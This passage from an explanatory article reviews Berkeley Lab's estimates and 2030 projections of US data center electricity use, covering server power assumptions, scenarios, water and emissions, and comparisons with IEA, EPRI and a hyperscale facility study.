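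The estimated average power of an H100 server depends on the operating assumptions. For training, it is 5.10 kilowatts with the low settings and 7.24 with the high ones. For inference, it is 3.57 kilowatts with the low settings and 4.64 with the high ones.

Across the country, servers use about 240 TWh in the low case and 380 in the high case. Storage adds 22 TWh and network equipment 23. Multiplying by PUE nearly reproduces the published totals:

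low: (240 + 22 + 23) × 1.15 ≈ 328 TWh

high: (380 + 22 + 23) × 1.35 ≈ 574 TWh

The small differences come from rounding. Most of the range therefore reflects uncertainty about AI servers, with cooling a smaller part.

Each end of the range is unlikely because it requires every assumption to push the estimate in the same direction. The group gave no central estimate or probabilities, so the midpoint is not a forecast. The low end also assumes that the surge in AI activity in late 2024 would not continue. But the group held the total number of servers fixed, so in the low case conventional servers replace the missing AI servers and offset some of the reduction in electricity use.

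### From energy to capacity

Terawatt-hours measure energy used over a year, but developers and utilities usually talk about capacity in gigawatts, the most power a facility could take at one time. To convert, the group divided by the hours in a year and then by the share of capacity in use, which they assumed to be 50%:

325 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 37 gigawatts on average; 37 ÷ 0.5 = 74 gigawatts

580 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 66 gigawatts on average; 66 ÷ 0.5 = 132 gigawatts

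Data centers use only part of their capacity because operators keep some in reserve for failures and maintenance. Smith and colleagues caution that the 50% utilization figure has little documentation. If utilization were 60%, the same electricity use would require only 62 to 110 gigawatts of capacity. Smith and colleagues also note that the capacity data centers request from the grid may differ from the amount of new generation utilities must build.

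### Water and emissions

Data centers directly consumed about 66 billion liters of water in 2023, mainly for cooling, up from 21.2 billion in 2014. Hyperscale facilities and colocation centers, which rent space to other companies, accounted for 84% of it. The 2023 total may be too low, because simulated water use was almost zero for one common cooling design, while some large operators report 0.1 to 0.3 liters per kilowatt-hour for similar systems. Using 0.2 liters per kilowatt-hour for that design would raise the average for hyperscale data centers by a quarter.

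Power plants consumed far more water generating electricity for data centers, nearly 800 billion liters. This complicates efforts to save water on site, because air-cooled chillers need no water but use more electricity than evaporative systems, and generating that electricity can consume water elsewhere.

The group estimated that data centers' electricity use caused 61 billion kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent in greenhouse gas emissions in 2023. They matched data center locations to the mix of power plants supplying each regional grid. Emissions averaged 0.34 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, almost the same as the national average of 0.35.

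These figures leave out companies' electricity contracts, such as deals to buy wind or solar power, and generators on their sites. The group had no facility-level data on either. The estimate is based on the grids where data centers are located, so it can differ widely from the emissions a company reports after counting its contracts. On-site generation could raise or lower the true figure, depending on the fuel.

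## How have the projections changed, and what does Shehabi conclude from them?

Berkeley Lab updated its figures in June 2026, with Shehabi as last author. The update uses shipment data from as late as November 2025 and extends the projections from 2028 to 2030. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, which is at the low end of the range in the 2024 report. They also lowered the figures for earlier years slightly. Their 14% growth rate for 2024 implies about 168 TWh in 2023, down from the 176 TWh published before.

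Unlike the 2024 report, the update has a central estimate, called the reference case. It reaches 464 TWh in 2028, near the middle of the old range of 325 to 580 TWh, and 649 TWh in 2030. This requires growth to speed up to 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, then average about 21% a year. The 2025 figure includes three quarters of actual shipments, but all later figures are forecasts.

In the reference case, data centers use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of US electricity. That share also depends on how much electricity everyone else uses. The group took its forecast of the national total from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. That forecast implies that all other uses grow by 926 TWh, or 24%, between 2024 and 2030. If they didn't grow at all, data centers would use about 14% of the total.

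### Fewer but more powerful chips

The 2028 figure stayed near the middle of the old range partly because large changes in the inputs offset one another. The match is therefore weak evidence that the 2024 assumptions were right.

IDC's forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 have fallen by as much as half since the group wrote the 2024 report. But its revenue forecasts rose during 2025, because buyers are moving to fewer, more expensive and more powerful chips. IDC counts future high-end GPUs as equivalents of one current model, Nvidia's B300, based on the number and size of the pieces of silicon in them. A later GPU with twice as much silicon would count as two. Power draw rises with the amount of silicon, so the group can estimate total power without knowing how Nvidia will package its next chips.

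The 2024 report counted only GPUs, but the update also counts custom AI chips, or ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits), which companies such as Google, Meta and Amazon design for their own use. ASICs made up 27% of the roughly seven million AI chips shipped in 2024, and the forecast for all AI chips in 2030 is 19 million. The ASIC counts are especially uncertain because these companies rarely disclose how many they install. IDC also uses its world total as its US forecast, although Google sells time on its chips in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Smith and colleagues found no data that would let them subtract the chips installed abroad.

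They also shortened the assumed lifetime of accelerated servers to 5 years. In the 2024 report, these servers had the same lifetime as any other, which had risen to 5.7 years by 2023. Smith and colleagues cite conflicting press reports on how long the hardware lasts. In one, an unnamed Google architect expected data center GPUs to last one to three years. In another, Google said it was still fully using eight-year-old chips.

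### What industry experts disputed

In October 2025 Berkeley Lab held a workshop to get industry's views on the model's assumptions. It took place at a summit of the Open Compute Project, through which companies share data center hardware designs. The Berkeley Lab group also consulted engineers individually. Experts disputed two of the assumptions about inference, and their suggested corrections would shift the projections in opposite directions.

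Several experts said that the 2024 report's 40% utilization figure for inference servers was much too high. Operators need enough servers to meet peak demand, so many are mostly idle the rest of the time. Smith and colleagues accepted this criticism and now assume that inference servers are about as busy as conventional servers in companies' own data centers, reaching 20% utilization in 2030.

Experts also thought the figure for idle power, 20% of rated power, was too low. Some operators keep servers in a more active state so they respond faster, and the experts suggested that idle power could then reach 50%. Smith and colleagues replied that 20% matches the Brookhaven measurements and that a hardware architect at a major chip manufacturer confirmed it, though the architect did not confirm that it holds once customers run the servers. The group kept 20% in the reference case and tested 30%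 as an alternative.

The eight-GPU H100 server from the 2024 calculation shows how much this matters. It draws 7.14 kilowatts at work and 2.04 when idle. Used for inference, it averaged 4.08 kilowatts under the 2024 assumptions. At 20% utilization it averages:

7.14 × 0.2 + 2.04 × 0.8 = 3.06 kilowatts

Halving the utilization lowers the average by only a quarter, and the server now uses more than half of its electricity while idle. With both utilization and idle power at 30%, the average is:

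7.14 × 0.3 + 3.06 × 0.7 = 4.28 kilowatts

Idle power accounts for more of that increase than utilization does. Raising only idle power gives an average of 3.88 kilowatts, compared with 3.57 from raising only utilization. If idle power were 50% of rated power, as the experts suggested, the server would average 5.51 kilowatts even at 20% utilization, more than in the 2024 report.

Smith and colleagues therefore fully adopted the correction that lowers their estimate and tested only part of the one that raises it. They did this because several experts agreed about utilization, while the claim about idle power conflicted with measurements. But those measurements come from a server at a research laboratory, and the disagreement is about how commercial operators set up their servers.

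### The four alternative scenarios

Each scenario changes one part of the reference case.

| Scenario | What changes | Electricity use in 2030 (TWh) | Difference from reference case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case | – | 649 | – |
| Consolidated Deployment | 15% fewer GPUs and ASICs | 578 | −10.8% |
| High ASIC | 15% more ASICs | 664 | +2.4% |
| Low Accelerator Lifetime | Accelerated servers last 4 years instead of 5 | 590 | −9.1% |
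| High Inference Energy | Idle power of 30% for AI servers and 30% utilization for inference | 782 | +20.6% |

The outer bounds are 521 and 843 TWh, or 9.5 and 15.3% of US electricity. As with the 2024 range, either bound is unlikely because every input would have to shift the estimate in the same direction. The group also varied the utilization of training servers between 75 and 85%.

The group assumes that companies buy the same number of chips however long servers last, so a shorter life leaves fewer chips running and lowers projected electricity use. If operators bought more chips to replace those that wore out, the reduction would be smaller.

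The High Inference Energy scenario has the same equipment as the reference case, so it needs the same grid connection. Smith and colleagues estimate this connection at 148 gigawatts, assuming that data centers use 50% of their capacity on average. In the high-energy scenario, data centers would use about 60%.

The update no longer varies operational power and PUE, two inputs that contributed to the 2024 range, because the group considers its data on them reliable. Fixing operational power now makes little difference, since raising it from 60 to 80% of rated power increases the H100 server's average power at 20% utilization only from 2.86 to 3.26 kilowatts.

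The discrepancy in PUE is harder to dismiss. Smith and colleagues estimate an average of 1.136 in 2030 for facilities serving AI equipment and 1.36 for all data centers. In the reference case, AI servers alone account for 55% of all data center electricity. If they all ran at 1.136, the remaining equipment would need a PUE of about 2 to bring the average up to 1.36, far worse than the national average of 1.6 in 2014. The update does not explain this discrepancy. If AI servers ran at 1.136 and the rest at the 2024 average of 1.45, projected electricity use for 2030 would be roughly 70 TWh lower.

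### Other forecasts for 2030

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, have also published forecasts that cover the same year. *AI data center energy in 2026* (Mytton, 2026) compiles both organizations' figures for 2024 and the IEA's for 2030. EPRI's range for 2030 is from Smith and colleagues.

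| Source | 2024 (TWh) | 2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| IEA | 183 | 426 |
| EPRI | 177–192 | about 390–800 |
| Berkeley Lab | 192 | 649 (521–843) |

The IEA and Berkeley Lab have nearly the same estimates of data center electricity use in 2024, but the IEA projects growth of about 15% a year and Berkeley Lab projects 22%. Smith and colleagues describe the IEA's method as broadly consistent with their own and attribute the gap to different assumptions about shipments of servers and AI chips. That explanation is plausible because the IEA published in early 2025, while Berkeley Lab's update uses chip forecasts from December 2025.

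EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) bases its projections on sites instead of chips. It combines state-level data on operating capacity, construction in progress and announced plans into low, medium and high scenarios. This helps utilities see where demand will appear, but developers don't build everything they announce. Mytton considers forecasts from project pipelines the best view for grid planning, but thinks they are closer to a record of claims on future power than to a direct forecast.

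EPRI's range is 9 to 17% of US electricity. Its upper figure is a slightly larger share than Berkeley Lab's, 15.3%, but less electricity, about 800 TWh compared with 843. EPRI must therefore be assuming a smaller national total, roughly 4,700 TWh compared with 5,500. The two may also count different things, because EPRI names cryptocurrency among the causes of growth and Berkeley Lab excludes mining.

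Koomey, a co-author of the 2024 report but not of the update, doubts such forecasts in general. According to Latitude Media's *A skeptic’s take on AI electricity load growth*, a summary of a podcast interview, he believes that the conventional wisdom relies on questionable sources such as Nvidia's business plan. He also discussed how time lags and proprietary data make precise estimates difficult. In the summary, Latitude Media does not link these doubts to Berkeley Lab, and it recommends the 2024 report to listeners.

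Some of them nevertheless apply to the laboratory's work. It buys its shipment data from analysts who rely partly on manufacturers' reports of planned production. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts become less certain beyond the period covered by product orders, which is six months to two years. They compared IDC's figures with Omdia's and included the scenario with 15% fewer chips partly in case IDC lowers its forecasts again.

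### A count of the largest facilities

Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, estimated past electricity use one facility at a time. They compiled records of 403 hyperscale data centers that operated between May 2024 and April 2025 and checked them against satellite images. The average facility had a capacity of 39.9 megawatts, which makes about 16.1 gigawatts in all. They then assumed that the facilities used 58% of this on average:

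16.1 gigawatts × 0.58 × 8,760 hours ≈ 82 TWh

Using 48% or 70% instead gives 68 or 99 TWh. *Nature Sustainability* published the study in November 2026. In *America’s biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries*, Edwards (2026) reported the central figure as about 1.8% of US electricity.

This is well under half of Berkeley Lab's 192 TWh, but the two figures don't conflict, because Guidi and colleagues left out smaller data centers and missed some large ones. Using IEA figures, they calculate that hyperscale facilities used about 120 TWh in 2024 and that their sample covers 56 to 82% of that. Their total can't confirm Berkeley Lab's either, because they had no meter readings and had to assume how much of its capacity each facility uses.

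The study attributes about 21 TWh of demand, a quarter of the total, to Virginia. Virginia, Oregon, Ohio and Iowa together account for more than half. A national percentage doesn't show this concentration, which matters a great deal to the utilities in those states.

Guidi's group also assumes that data centers use more of their capacity than the 50% Berkeley Lab assumes, although the two groups define capacity somewhat differently. At 58% use, Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh would require about 128 gigawatts of grid connections instead of 148.

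### What Shehabi has said himself

Shehabi has emphasized how quickly the industry has changed. When Berkeley Lab announced the 2024 report, he said there was "so much difference in the industry" compared with 2016. One difference is that operators now put much more power in each server rack. In Berkeley Lab's *Addressing data center energy efficiency challenges posed by the growth of AI* (2024), he described racks going from 3–5 kilowatts to as much as 100 kilowatts, about the rated power of ten H100 servers.

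In the update, Smith, Shehabi and their co-authors conclude that electricity use is growing mainly because companies are buying more accelerated servers and each one has a higher rated power. Newer chips do more computing with each kilowatt-hour, but demand for computing is growing faster than efficiency.

In his February 2025 webinar, Shehabi defended forecasts only for the next three or four years. By that standard, the update's 2028 figure is reasonable, but its 2030 figure, five years after the data, is at or beyond the limit.

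Shehabi has said that understanding what causes the growth in electricity use can help identify ways to improve efficiency. The update lists areas to examine, including chip design, the scheduling of computing jobs, power distribution, backup power and cooling. Unlike the 2016 report, it does not estimate how much electricity improvements in these areas could save, and all its scenarios assume that current trends and practices continue.

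Better data would help with forecasting and efficiency. Shehabi noted gaps in the available information in his webinar slides, and the update calls for more direct measurement of equipment and for the industry to help collect data. Falco Bargagli Stoffi, a co-author of the *Nature Sustainability* study, wants some of that information to be public. In UCLA's *These U.S. data centers use four times the power used in LA*, he said publishing it would help communities and policymakers judge the environmental effects of the industry's growth.

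The update also proposes research on when data centers use electricity, as well as how much they use in a year. This would include how the grid and on-site generation could supply data centers, and whether operators could shift some computing to other times. An operator that postponed work from hours of peak demand could do more computing with the same power plants.
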